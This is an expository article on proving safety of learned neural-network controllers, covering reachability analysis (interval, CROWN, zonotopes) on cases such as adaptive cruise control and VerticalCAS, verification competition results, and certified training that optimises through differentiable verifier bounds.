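# Verified safety constraints for learned controllers, and why non-differentiable code makes them hard to learn

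## Learned controllers, the code around them, and what a verified safety constraint says

A controller is the part of a system that reads the system's state and chooses the next action. Thermostats, autopilots and cruise control all contain one. In a learned controller, a neural network chooses the action. The network is a long formula whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, are set by training on examples rather than by an engineer. The thing being controlled, such as a car, an aircraft or a computer network, is called the plant. The controller and plant form a closed loop because every action changes the state that the controller reads next.

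A safety constraint is a requirement on that loop, for instance that a car never comes closer than a set distance to the one ahead. Verifying it means proving that every run of the loop, from every starting state under consideration, meets it. Researchers have such proofs for some small learned controllers. Training a network so that the proof will succeed is a separate problem. It gets much harder when ordinary hand-written code stands between the network and the plant, because the standard training method relies on gradients and branching code often doesn't have them.

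### A car that follows another car

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at the driver's chosen speed until a slower car ahead makes that unsafe, and then holds a distance. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, the record of a yearly competition between verification tools, set out a version that serves the field as a shared test case. The plant is two cars on a straight road, and six numbers describe its state: the position, speed and acceleration of each car. The controller is a network of five layers with 20 neurons each. Every tenth of a second it receives the set speed (30 metres per second), the desired time gap (1.4 seconds), its own car's speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed. Its output is a commanded acceleration c. Each car then moves according to

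x′ = v,  v′ = a,  a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

where x is position, v speed, a acceleration, and the prime marks a rate of change. The last term is air drag. The rest of the third equation describes a delay: the car does not obey a command at once, and its true acceleration covers roughly 63 per cent of the way to the commanded value in half a second.

In the test scenario, the lead car suddenly brakes with a command of −2. At that moment the gap is between 79 and 100 metres, the lead car is travelling at 32 to 32.2 metres per second, and the following car at 30 to 30.2. For the next five seconds, the gap must never fall below 10 metres plus 1.4 times the following car's speed, which is about 52 metres at the start. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) proved that the gap meets this requirement for a version of the plant that advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, and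 the computation took half a second.

### Safety is a fact about runs

A single output of the network is not enough to determine whether the car is safe. Mild braking may be ample at a gap of 90 metres but far too little at 55, and because of the delay, a command has most of its effect after the network has issued several more.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues one of five advisories every second: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Researchers have often verified its neural-network version, but mostly for open-loop properties, which concern one execution of a network in isolation, such as whether an intruder approaching from straight ahead triggers a turn. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the closed loop instead, under assumptions that favoured the system: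 perfect sensors, an aircraft that turns the instant it is told to, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They usually found a starting state that ends in a near mid-air collision in less than a minute of analysis. In one of these encounters, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's line of flight when the system turned it back into the intruder's path.

A condition on single outputs can be enough for safety, but only after somebody has proved that it is. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) consider a car on a road six units wide, in a crosswind that shifts by at most 1 per time step, with a position sensor that errs by at most 0.25. They show by induction over the time steps that the car never leaves the road, provided that whenever the current sensor reading p and the previous reading q both lie within 3.25 of the centre line, the network's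 output plus 2p − q stays strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. A verifier can check this condition without any notion of time, because all the reasoning about time is in the induction, which concerns the plant and the code around the network.

### Where the code comes in

Few real systems connect a network directly to the actuators. Cruise control, for example, needs code to switch between two modes. In *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020), the car uses speed control when the distance to the lead car is at least the safe distance, and spacing control otherwise. Further code limits commands to what the brakes or engine can deliver.

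ACAS Xu began as a very large lookup table, which engineers compressed by a factor of 1000 into 45 networks. Ordinary code picks the network to run from the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine). VerticalCAS, a related system for climbing and descending and one of Sasaki and colleagues' test cases, has nine networks. Each network scores nine possible advisories, and the code issues the one with the highest score. When two scores are nearly equal, a tiny change in them can therefore give the pilot a quite different instruction.

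Fallback rules also add branches. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend an arrangement called Simplex, in which a monitor watches the learned controller and switches to a simpler, verified one when it detects unsafe behaviour.

A program that combines neural networks with human-written code of this sort is a neurosymbolic program. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) point out in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* that the symbolic part can be any computer program. Yang and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution*, give a definition precise enough to calculate with. A program has a finite set of locations, which are roughly its line numbers, and a set of real-valued variables. Transitions lead from one location to the next. Each transition has a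 guard, which is a condition such as y ≤ 1 that must hold for the program to take it, and an update, which assigns new values to the variables and may call a network to compute them. At most one of the guards on the transitions out of a location can hold at a time, so every starting state produces exactly one run.

The plant's equations are written as further updates, so one program can describe the entire control loop. A control-flow path is one sequence of branches through that program, and the number of paths grows quickly. Yang and Chaudhuri's thermostat program passes 20 times through a loop that either heats or cools, which gives 2²⁰ conceivable paths, a little over a million.

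### What a safety property fixes

A safety property names a set of starting states, a set of unsafe states and a horizon, which is the length of time for which the property must hold. In Akinwande and colleagues' notation the loop advances by

x(t+1) = x(t) + (F(x(t)) + B·u(x(t)) + ε)·δ

Here F is the plant's own motion, u(x) is the network's output, B routes that output to the variables it drives, ε is any disturbance within stated bounds and δ is the time step. Let X(t) be the set of all states the loop can reach at step t from anywhere in the starting set. The system is safe if X(t) contains no unsafe state at any step from 0 to T. For cruise control, T is 50. Logicians write the same requirement with an operator for "always". *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes this and other common temporal operators.

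A verdict of "safe" means little without these details. *NNV* (2020), the paper on a verification tool of that name, reports on a cruise controller that was safe when the lead car started at 29 to 30 metres per second and unsafe when it started at 24 to 25. When a nonlinear model of the cars replaced the linear one used in training, the controller was unsafe even in the faster range. Bak and Tran also found that safety depended on the starting set. They studied a version of ACAS Xu that rounds off the state before running the networks, and could prove it safe when the aircraft flies at 1000 to 1200 feet per second. In the original system, they found a collision at 964 feet per second, just below that range.

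The time horizon matters as much. Suppose the following car in the cruise-control scenario ignored the braking car and held 30.2 metres per second. By the equations of motion, the gap would shrink from 79 metres to about 67 in five seconds from the tightest starting state, still well above the required 52. So a controller that never responds to the lead car satisfies the property. If the lead car kept braking, the same controller would break the distance rule before the seventh second.

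Proving safety with no time limit requires an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) gives one for a simplified cruise control. The invariant is p > 0 and 2B·p ≥ v², where p is the gap, v is the relative speed and B is the strongest available braking. The second inequality means that the gap is at least the distance needed to eliminate the difference in speed under full braking. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, that distance is 10 metres. A controller whose every action preserves the invariant can always brake in time to avoid a collision.

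### A guarantee against a good average

Bak and Tran compared their analysis with random simulation, running a hundred batches of 1.5 million encounters in each of two settings. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. With the aircraft at different altitudes and converging, the average was 0.07, so more than nine in ten batches contained none. In the few collisions that simulation found in this second setting, the aircraft's speed never exceeded 343 feet per second, so simulation missed the collision at 964 feet per second, which belongs to the same setting.

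A simulation average estimates how often a system fails under a particular mix of encounters. This estimate is indispensable for judging overall risk, but it changes with the mix and cannot rule out a failure. A proof covers every state in the starting set, however rare, but only for the plant model and horizon in its statement. Zheng and colleagues add that good benchmark results for one model do not establish that the system containing it behaves correctly, since assumptions can get lost at each boundary between components.

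### The learning problem

The symbol θ denotes the network's parameters. Ordinary training adjusts θ to bring the network's outputs close to a set of examples, such as an expert driver's actions in recorded situations. The data loss Q(θ) measures how far the outputs are from those examples, often as the average squared difference.

Gradient descent is the usual way to make Q(θ) small. For each parameter, calculus supplies a slope: how fast Q rises or falls when that one number grows a little and the others stay put. The list of all these slopes is the gradient, ∇Q(θ). Training moves every parameter a small distance against its slope,

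θ ← θ − η∇Q(θ)

with a small step size η, then computes the slopes afresh at the new position and repeats, often many thousands of times. It resembles walking downhill in fog by feeling the ground underfoot. The slopes come from the chain rule, which multiplies together the slopes of all the operations that lie between a parameter and the loss. If one of those operations has slope zero, the product along that route is zero as well, and at a point where an operation jumps there is no slope.

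Safety needs a number of its own. Yang and Chaudhuri give each state a value Unsafe(s), which is 0 if the state is safe and positive otherwise, for example the distance to the nearest safe state. They add up these values along a run and take the largest total over all starting states:

C(θ) = max over starting states s of [the sum of Unsafe along the run from s]

This is the safety loss. It is zero exactly when every run is safe, and otherwise it measures the worst violation, which tells a learning procedure more than a bare "unsafe" would. Nobody can compute the maximum by running the program, because the starting states are infinitely many. Verifiers bound it instead, most simply with interval analysis, which pushes whole ranges of values through the program at once. The learning problem in full is

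minimise Q(θ) subject to C(θ) ≤ 0

Since C(θ) is never negative, the constraint means C(θ) = 0. The task is to find the parameters that fit the examples best among those that make every run safe. The common alternative, penalising unsafe behaviour in a reward function, does not require every run to be safe, and Manganaris and colleagues list unsafe behaviour among its consequences.

Yang and Chaudhuri were the first to state this problem and try to solve it for networks embedded in code with branches. Earlier work had dealt with parts of it. Some researchers verified networks in isolation, and some of them also used the verifier during training, mainly to make models such as image classifiers robust to small changes in their input. Researchers on program synthesis had studied how to fill in unknown constants in ordinary code so that it is correct on every input, but their methods did not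 use modern gradient-based learning and were impractical for programs containing networks. Others had verified finished combinations of network and code without training them.

### A program small enough to check by hand

Yang and Chaudhuri illustrate the difficulty with a program of a few lines:

```
input x, anywhere from -5 to 5
y = network(x)
if y <= 1:
    z = x + 10
else:
    z = x - 5
require z <= 1
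```

The network's output y affects z only by deciding which branch the program takes. When y is at most 1, z equals x + 10. Since x runs from −5 to 5, z then runs from 5 to 15, and all of those values break the requirement. When y is greater than 1, z equals x − 5 and runs from −10 to 0, where every value is allowed. The program is therefore safe exactly when the network outputs more than 1 for every x between −5 and 5. Even a very small network can do that, for instance by returning 2 for every x.

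The example also shows how the two losses can conflict. Suppose the training examples follow the rule y = x/5. A network that reproduces them perfectly has a data loss of zero, but its output never exceeds 1, so every run is unsafe. If the violation is the amount by which z exceeds 1, a run through the x + 10 branch has a violation of x + 9, and the safety loss is 14, reached at x = 5. The best network that satisfies the constraint keeps its output just above 1 everywhere and fits the examples less well.

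Suppose a network outputs 1 or less only for x between 4.99 and 5, a thousandth of the input range, and is right everywhere else. The average violation is about 0.014, and a test on 100 random inputs would miss the fault nine times in ten, but the safety loss is still 14. If the faulty interval moves to the other end of the range, next to −5, the loss falls to about 4. It can't fall further while the fault remains, because any run through the x + 10 branch has a violation of at least 4. So however the network changes, its loss must jump from at least 4 to 0 when it becomes safe, and gradient descent has no slope to follow across that jump.

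## How a verifier bounds every run of a controller and its code

A verifier bounds the safety loss by computing with sets of states instead of single runs. It starts with the set of all initial states, computes a set containing every state the next operation can produce from them, and repeats this until it reaches the horizon. Each set is an over-approximation, meaning it contains every state the system can reach at that point and possibly some it cannot. If no set contains an unsafe state, every run is safe. The analysis is sound, which means it never certifies an unsafe system as safe, but it may fail to prove that a safe system is safe.

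### A box through a two-neuron network

The simplest set is a box, which stores a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each variable. A network layer first forms weighted sums of its inputs, z = Wx + b (the affine step), and then applies a fixed function to each sum. The most common such function, the ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. In the affine step, a positive weight gives its smallest product at the lower limit of its input, and a negative weight at the upper limit. Neuron i therefore has the bounds

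lower zᵢ = bᵢ + (sum of Wᵢⱼ·lⱼ over positive weights) + (sum of Wᵢⱼ·uⱼ over negative weights)

upper zᵢ = bᵢ + (sum of Wᵢⱼ·uⱼ over positive weights) + (sum of Wᵢⱼ·lⱼ over negative weights)

The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it maps these limits to max(0, lower zᵢ) and max(0, upper zᵢ).

Suppose a network has two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. The output is y = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂). The affine step gives z₁ the range 0 to 2 and z₂ the range −1 to 1. After the ReLU, the ranges are 0 to 2 and 0 to 1. The output box therefore runs from 0 − 1 = −1 to 2 − 0 = 2.

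In fact y never falls below 0. For y to reach −1, the first neuron would have to output 0 and the second 1. The first outputs 0 only at x₁ = x₂ = 0, and the second outputs 1 only at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so no input does both. The box records the limits of each neuron but does not record that both read the same inputs.

### Why boxes swell in a loop

Interval arithmetic's loss of precision is tolerable within one small network, but in a control loop the output of each step is the input of the next, so the errors compound. Suppose the state x lies between −1 and 1, the controller issues u = −0.5x, and the next state is x + u. Every run then halves its distance from zero at each step. Interval arithmetic adds the range of x (−1 to 1) to the range of u (−0.5 to 0.5) and gets −1.5 to 1.5, because it treats the two as unrelated, even though the controller works by choosing u to oppose x. After ten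 steps the computed range is about −58 to 58, while every real run is within 0.001 of zero.

*POLAR-Express* (2023) therefore states that an analysis must track such dependencies across the loop and over many time steps to produce tight reachable sets. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, measured the effect of losing these dependencies, using a model of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. An interval-based tool returned sets of infinite volume in up to 95 per cent of trials, and its sets stayed loose even after Shen and Chou cut each starting box into 64 pieces.

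### Sets that remember where they came from

Linear bounds of the kind that a method called CROWN computes enclose the network between two linear functions of its inputs. They replace each ReLU whose input can have either sign by a pair of straight lines. For an input z between l and u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line can be zero. In the example, this gives ReLU(z₂) ≤ (z₂ + 1)/2. CROWN starts at the output and substitutes backwards until only the inputs remain:

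y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5

The smallest value on the input box is −0.5, so the error is half that of interval arithmetic. The tighter bound requires a backward pass for each layer whose neurons need bounds, whereas interval arithmetic needs only one forward pass in total.

A zonotope writes every variable as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols, each of which ranges from −1 to 1. The inputs become x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂. Affine steps are exact in this form, and each uncertain ReLU adds a new symbol for the gap between its two lines. The output is y = 0.75 + 0.25e₁ + 0.75e₂ − 0.25e₃, which again ranges from −0.5 to 2. In the loop that halves its state, a zonotope is exact because x = e and u = −0.5e add up to 0.5e. But the number of symbols grows at every step, so a tool has to merge some of them from time to time, which loses precision.

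Taylor models go further by using a polynomial plus an interval that covers the remaining error. They suit nonlinear plant equations well, but a cubic polynomial in 12 variables has up to 455 coefficients. Shen and Chou keep only the linear terms and a restricted quadratic term, which makes the computation well suited to a graphics processor. For six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables, they bounded 100 time steps in about 0.2 seconds. The resulting sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in the position variables as those from 100,000 sampled runs. Sampling can only underestimate the reachable set, so the true excess is probably smaller.

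Splitting the input box helps all these methods, since straight lines fit a curve better on a short stretch. With eight pieces, Shen and Chou cut the volume of one reachable set from 92 to 28 but roughly doubled the computing time. Splitting at a neuron is more thorough. In the example, y = 2x₂ where z₂ is positive and y = x₁ + x₂ elsewhere, which together give the exact range 0 to 2. However, each additional neuron split can double the number of cases. The best verifiers of isolated networks combine linear bounds with selective splitting. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of them, α,β-CROWN, came first in that year's contest, which had eight teams and 25 sets of test problems.

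### Around the loop

A closed-loop analysis alternates between the network and the plant. In Shen and Chou's version, each control interval begins with CROWN, which takes the set of current states and computes bounds on the command as linear functions of the state. The analysis then holds the command fixed, as the real system does until its next reading, and follows the plant's equations through several shorter steps. The set of states at the end of the interval becomes the network's input for the next one. For the cruise-control problem, this cycle repeats 50 times.

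The plant moves continuously, so the verifier must also bound its state between time steps. It picks a candidate range for the whole step and checks it. For example, suppose x′ = −x, x starts between 0.9 and 1, and the candidate range for the next tenth of a second is 0.8 to 1. Within that range, the rate of change is between −1 and −0.8, so x drops by at most 0.1 during the step and stays between 0.8 and 1. When the computed range lies within the candidate range, as it does here, the candidate range contains every true solution throughout the step. Otherwise the verifier widens the candidate range and tries again.

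Precision depends heavily on how the analysis connects the plant and the network. According to Shen and Chou, earlier tools converted the plant's Taylor model into a plain box before passing it to the network, which discards the dependencies at every control step. Their own tool keeps the linear form throughout, but long horizons remain hard for it. When they made the horizon for a quadrotor controller five times longer, 42 per cent of the trajectories ended in sets of infinite volume. Splitting reduced that share to 24 per cent.

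### What to do at a branch

Branches in the surrounding code pose a different problem, because a guard can be true for some states in a set and false for others. In the earlier program, x lies between −5 and 5, and the code computes z = x + 10 if the network's output y is at most 1, and z = x − 5 otherwise. If the verifier's bounds on y are 0.5 and 1.5, both branches are possible.

A verifier can follow each path separately, keeping one set with z from 5 to 15 and another with z from −10 to 0. This loses no information, but each later branch can double the number of sets. The thermostat with 20 passes through its loop could need a million sets, although the verifier can drop any path whose set is empty.

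The other option is to join the results into one set that contains both, so that each program location still has only one set. But the smallest interval containing both ranges is −10 to 15, which includes values between 0 and 5 that no run produces. If a later line required z to stay out of the range from 1 to 4, the proof would fail even though every run would comply. Joining also creates a problem for a learner that relies on these bounds, which is related to the trouble that branches cause for gradients.

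A ReLU is a small branch, and verifiers handle it in the same two ways as a branch in code. They can split at the neuron and follow each path separately, or they can join the paths, as CROWN does by bounding the ReLU with one line above and one below.

Many analyses of controllers with modes keep states separate only when their modes differ. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) does this for ACAS Xu, where the last turn command determines which network runs next. The paper represents the reachable set as pairs, each combining a box of aircraft positions and headings with one of the five commands. If boxes with different commands were joined, the resulting box would have to go through the networks for all of those commands.

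*Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) avoids the choice by adding symbols that can only be −1 or 1. Each combination of their values picks out one piece, so a single object represents many separate pieces exactly. The tool has to sort through the combinations later, when it simplifies the set or checks it against the unsafe region. On a pendulum with a wide starting set, this method succeeded in 40 minutes, while the four other tools tested either diverged or stopped early. On a narrow starting set, it succeeded in 312 seconds, but three of the other tools took less than one second.

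### Proofs without a time limit

These proofs cover a finite horizon. The cruise-control proof covers five seconds, and extending it to a longer trip would require more steps, with wider and wider sets. An invariant removes this limit because the proof has to consider only one step, from any state that satisfies the invariant.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, combines a theorem prover with a neural network verifier. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are allowed in each state and leaves the choice among them to the controller. In differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that mix assignments, choices and loops with differential equations, one can prove that any controller that keeps to the envelope keeps the system within the invariant for ever. The theorem prover,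 KeYmaera X, checks this proof. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the same prover to neural car control. The network verifier then considers single executions of the network and looks for a state inside the invariant where the network chooses an action outside the envelope. If a sound verifier finds none, the control loop is safe with no time limit.

The cruise-control invariant 2B·p ≥ v² illustrates such an envelope. In the earlier example, it required a gap p of 10 metres at a closing speed v of 10 metres per second. The envelope always allows full braking. If the controller acts every tenth of a second, coasting uses up one metre of gap before the next decision, so the envelope allows it only at a gap of at least 11 metres. Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared requires about 11.4 metres.

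The condition is quadratic in v, but fast network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore enclose the curve between straight line segments and pass the linear problems to such a verifier. An apparent counterexample may come from the gap between the curve and the segments, so they check each one exactly. This is feasible because the network is linear on any region where no ReLU's input changes sign. For cruise control, the method took 47 to 300 seconds to either prove the network safe or list all its faults.

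However, someone has to supply the envelope and the invariant. For cruise control and aircraft avoidance, control theorists had already worked them out. Teuber and colleagues say a more basic obstacle to further case studies is that few available neural controllers are safe over an infinite horizon.

### A failed proof does not show danger

*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) shows that it is undecidable whether a loop with a ReLU controller ever reaches a given set of states, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question for every such loop. Researchers had already proved the same for sufficiently complex plants with no controller, including hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches. The 2024 result holds even when the plant only feeds the network's output back as its next input.

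Schilling and Zimmermann's proof uses a network to simulate a two-counter machine, a minimal computer with a numbered list of instructions and two whole-number counters. Each instruction adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. The machine's state consists of three numbers, the current line and the values of the two counters. The network has three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, and it carries out one instruction each time it runs. The loop reaches the state "last line" exactly when the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide for all such machines whether they halt.

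The result concerns runs of unlimited length. For one pass through a ReLU network with linear conditions, an exact answer can always be computed, but the problem is NP-complete, and known exact methods can take time exponential in the number of neurons. In both cases, practical tools over-approximate and return one of three verdicts. "Verified" means that the over-approximated sets avoid the unsafe states. "Falsified" requires an actual run that breaks the requirement. "Unknown" covers every other case, where the controller may be dangerous or the sets may just be too loose to prove it safe.

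### What the tools proved in 2026

The 2026 competition on neural control systems that Sasaki and colleagues report had four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) and 12 test cases. All the networks have fewer than a thousand neurons and at most five hidden layers, and the plants have at most 12 state variables. These are results for some of the cases:

| Test case | State variables | Hidden layers | Tools with a proof (seconds) |
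|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 neurons | immrax 0.1, JuliaReach 0.5, CROWN-Reach 2.9, CORA 3.2 |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 1 of 500 | JuliaReach 7.1, CORA 8.0, CROWN-Reach 10.5 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | CORA 33, CROWN-Reach 3,466 |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 of 64 | CROWN-Reach 135, CORA 412 |
| Robot navigation, training on sets | 4 | 2 of 64 | CORA 2.3, JuliaReach 7.6, CROWN-Reach 22, immrax 33 |
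| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | none |

CROWN-Reach's proof for the quadrotor divides the starting set into 1,024 boxes. The two navigation controllers do the same task and are the same size, but one was trained on sets rather than single points, which made it far easier to verify. Certified training is based on this idea.

In the docking case, a spacecraft approaching another must stay below a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. Simulated runs look stable, but the reachable set CORA computes grows explosively, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to the nonlinear requirement. The margin is also thin, since the speed in the worst corner of the starting set is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403. A reachable set two per cent too wide would therefore overlap the unsafe region. JuliaReach found a proof after halving the range of starting velocities.

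For CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, only CORA succeeded, and only with a starting set shrunk to 40 per cent of its width in each dimension. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so the analysis has to repeat the control loop 500 times.

A verdict on a controller can depend heavily on how the system is modeled. Three tools proved the single pendulum's controller safe. The fourth, immrax, models the network as reacting continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds, and the same controller fails under that assumption. The tools were faster on some cases than in 2025, but they solved essentially the same ones.

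### VerticalCAS: nine networks and a stored advisory

VerticalCAS, the relative of ACAS Xu that issues climb and descent advisories, is the competition's only case with discrete code of the kind found in real avionics. Its networks also replace a table. A current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory, too little for the full tables of such systems (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, 2026). In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), nine networks shrink a VerticalCAS table from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes and give the correct advisory 94.9 per cent of the time. They differ from the table on about one advisory in twenty, so a safety proof for the table would not carry over to them.

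The competition's version has four state variables: the intruder's altitude relative to the pilot's aircraft (h, in feet), that aircraft's climb rate, the number of seconds until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the last advisory. Once a second, the stored advisory selects one of the nine networks, which takes the other three variables as input. The advisory with the highest of the network's nine scores (the argmax) becomes the next advisory. The code stores it, and the pilot responds. For most advisories, the pilot can choose among three accelerations. An order to climb at 1500 feet per minute, for instance, allows g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is the acceleration of gravity. Julian and Kochenderfer, who designed the system, had allowed any acceleration from g/4 to g/3 in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019).

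For ten seconds, h must stay outside the band from −100 to 100 feet, whatever the pilot chooses. The pilot has three options each second, so there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences of choices, even if the advisories never vary.

None of the four tools handles this combination as it stands. CORA and JuliaReach don't support several controllers in discrete time, so their developers wrote special code, and the results for immrax do not include this case. CROWN-Reach handles the argmax by bounding all nine scores over the current set and checking that the same advisory has the highest score everywhere in it. As long as this holds, the analysis continues with one set and one network instead of branching. The participating tools also ran the four possible starting climb rates one at a time. They assumed that the pilot either always takes the middle acceleration or always takes the one that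 brings the aircraft closer together.

| Starting climb rate (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | verified | verified |
| −22.5 | verified | falsified |
| −25.5 | falsified | falsified |
| −28.5 | falsified | falsified |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on every entry, JuliaReach ran only the middle rule, and every run took less than half a second. The second row shows why checking only the middle rule is risky. If the intruder is 129 feet below and the system orders a climb at once and repeats it, h gets no closer to zero than about −103 with the middle acceleration. With the weakest permitted acceleration, h reaches about −98 in the third second, which is inside the forbidden band. A proof for the middle rule is therefore weak evidence that the system meets the requirement as stated. A proof for the worst rule is better evidence, but it still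 doesn't fully establish the requirement, because an acceleration that looks harmless now could lead the networks to a different advisory later.

No controller could pass the tests in the last two rows, so these results reveal less about the networks than they seem to. At −28.5 feet per second, even the strongest permitted climb from the first second brings h to −97 or closer after two seconds, from every starting altitude in the set. At −25.5, the same happens from the nearest starting altitude. The aircraft would not have collided in these tests either. The requirement ignores horizontal distance, and the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation when the test ends.

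The hybrid zonotopes with their two-valued symbols handle all the pilot's choices together. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* first determines which advisories can occur in a region around the test. After "clear of conflict", the next advisory can be "clear of conflict" again or a climb. Repeating this step adds two stronger climb advisories and then no more, so the analysis can ignore the networks for the other five advisories as long as the aircraft stays in the region. The analysis then falsified the requirement in 0.8 seconds.

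Teuber and colleagues examined VerticalCAS over an unlimited horizon, with larger networks (six hidden layers of 45 neurons) and a proven envelope from earlier work on aircraft avoidance. For an intruder in level flight, they verified the networks that run after "do not climb" and "do not descend", each in under half an hour, but excluded any "clear of conflict" advisory that these networks give. The six networks that run after an order to climb or descend were all unsafe. Listing every fault took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network and produced from 5,259 to 49,428 separate regions of unsafe inputs. Here the faults belong to the networks, because every state inside the invariant still has a safe way out. In one fault, the pilot has been told to climb at 1500 feet per minute or more when the network switches the advisory to a descent at the same rate, and six seconds later the aircraft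 are in a near mid-air collision.

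## Training a controller through the verifier when everything is differentiable

A failed proof gives an engineer little information about how to change the network. But the verifier computes its bound from the network's parameters, and if every operation in that computation is differentiable, the chain rule gives the derivative of the bound with respect to each parameter. In certified training, the optimizer uses these derivatives to reduce the bound in the same way it reduces the data loss.

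*Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) introduced the idea with a system called DiffAI. Abstract interpretation means running a program on sets of values instead of single values, and DiffAI does this using only differentiable operations. At the same conference, Wong and Kolter presented a closely related method in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2018).

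Both methods were for classifiers that must withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to their input. If every pixel of an image may change by a small amount, the possible images form a box. The verifier passes this box through the network to get a range for each class's score. Training then computes the ordinary classification loss from the worst scores the ranges allow, which are the lowest for the right class and the highest for all others. Adversarial training, the older approach, searches the box for a single bad image and trains on that. It can miss a worse one, whereas the verifier's ranges cover every image in the box.

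Interval arithmetic shows why such bounds have slopes. If an input to a neuron has lower limit l, a positive weight W adds W·l to the neuron's lower limit, so that limit changes by l for each unit of W. The ReLU passes a slope on unchanged when its input is positive and blocks it when the input is negative. Ordinary training uses the same rules, but with one number per neuron instead of two. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2019) later extended DiffAI to image networks with 34 and 100 layers, using training objectives that mix losses on sets with losses on single examples.

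### One update by hand

For a controller, the quantity to push down is the safety loss C(θ). Let C̄(θ) be the verifier's upper bound on it. If C̄(θ) is zero, C(θ) is zero too and every run is safe. Certified training minimises

L(θ) = Q(θ) + λ·C̄(θ)

where Q(θ) is the data loss and λ is a positive weight. One update is

θ ← θ − η(∇Q(θ) + λ∇C̄(θ))

Take a loop with one state variable x, which starts between −1 and 1, and a controller u = −kx with a single parameter k. The next state is x + u, and it must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose the training examples come from a gentler controller with k = 0.1, so that Q = (k − 0.1)². A zonotope represents the next state as (1 − k)e, with e between −1 and 1. For k below 0.5, the worst violation is therefore 0.5 − k. At k = 0.2, the data loss has slope 0.2 and the violation has slope −1. With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the update is

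k ← 0.2 − 0.1 × (0.2 − 1) = 0.28

Further updates bring k to about 0.5, the weakest control that makes every run safe. But with λ = 0.5, the two slopes cancel at k = 0.35, and training stops there with a violation of 0.15. The weighted sum penalizes violations but does not enforce the constraint C(θ) = 0, so any guarantee has to come from a separate verification after training.

In a closed loop, a bound that ignores the link between state and command can have a gradient that pushes training in the wrong direction. Interval arithmetic, for example, treats x and u as unrelated, so its bound on the next state is 1 + k. This bound is sound, but it grows with k, so training on it would reduce k to zero and switch the controller off.

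### A safety horizon that grows during training

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, for instance by reaching a goal quickly. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) combines it with certified training. The method starts with a controller already trained by ordinary safe reinforcement learning and divides the starting set into a grid of boxes. Training then runs in phases. In phase k, the verifier bounds the states each box can reach after k steps, and any box whose bounds overlap the unsafe region goes into the loss. Phase k + 1 begins when no such box remains or the attempts for phase k run out.

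The penalty for a box must be zero when its bounds avoid the unsafe region and positive otherwise. For an obstacle that occupies the stretch from a to b, and a position between l and u, a suitable penalty is

max(u − a, 0) × max(b − l, 0)

If the obstacle lies between 2 and 3 and the bounds are 1.5 and 2.2, the penalty is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. The penalty is most sensitive to the upper bound u, so an update mainly lowers u towards 2.

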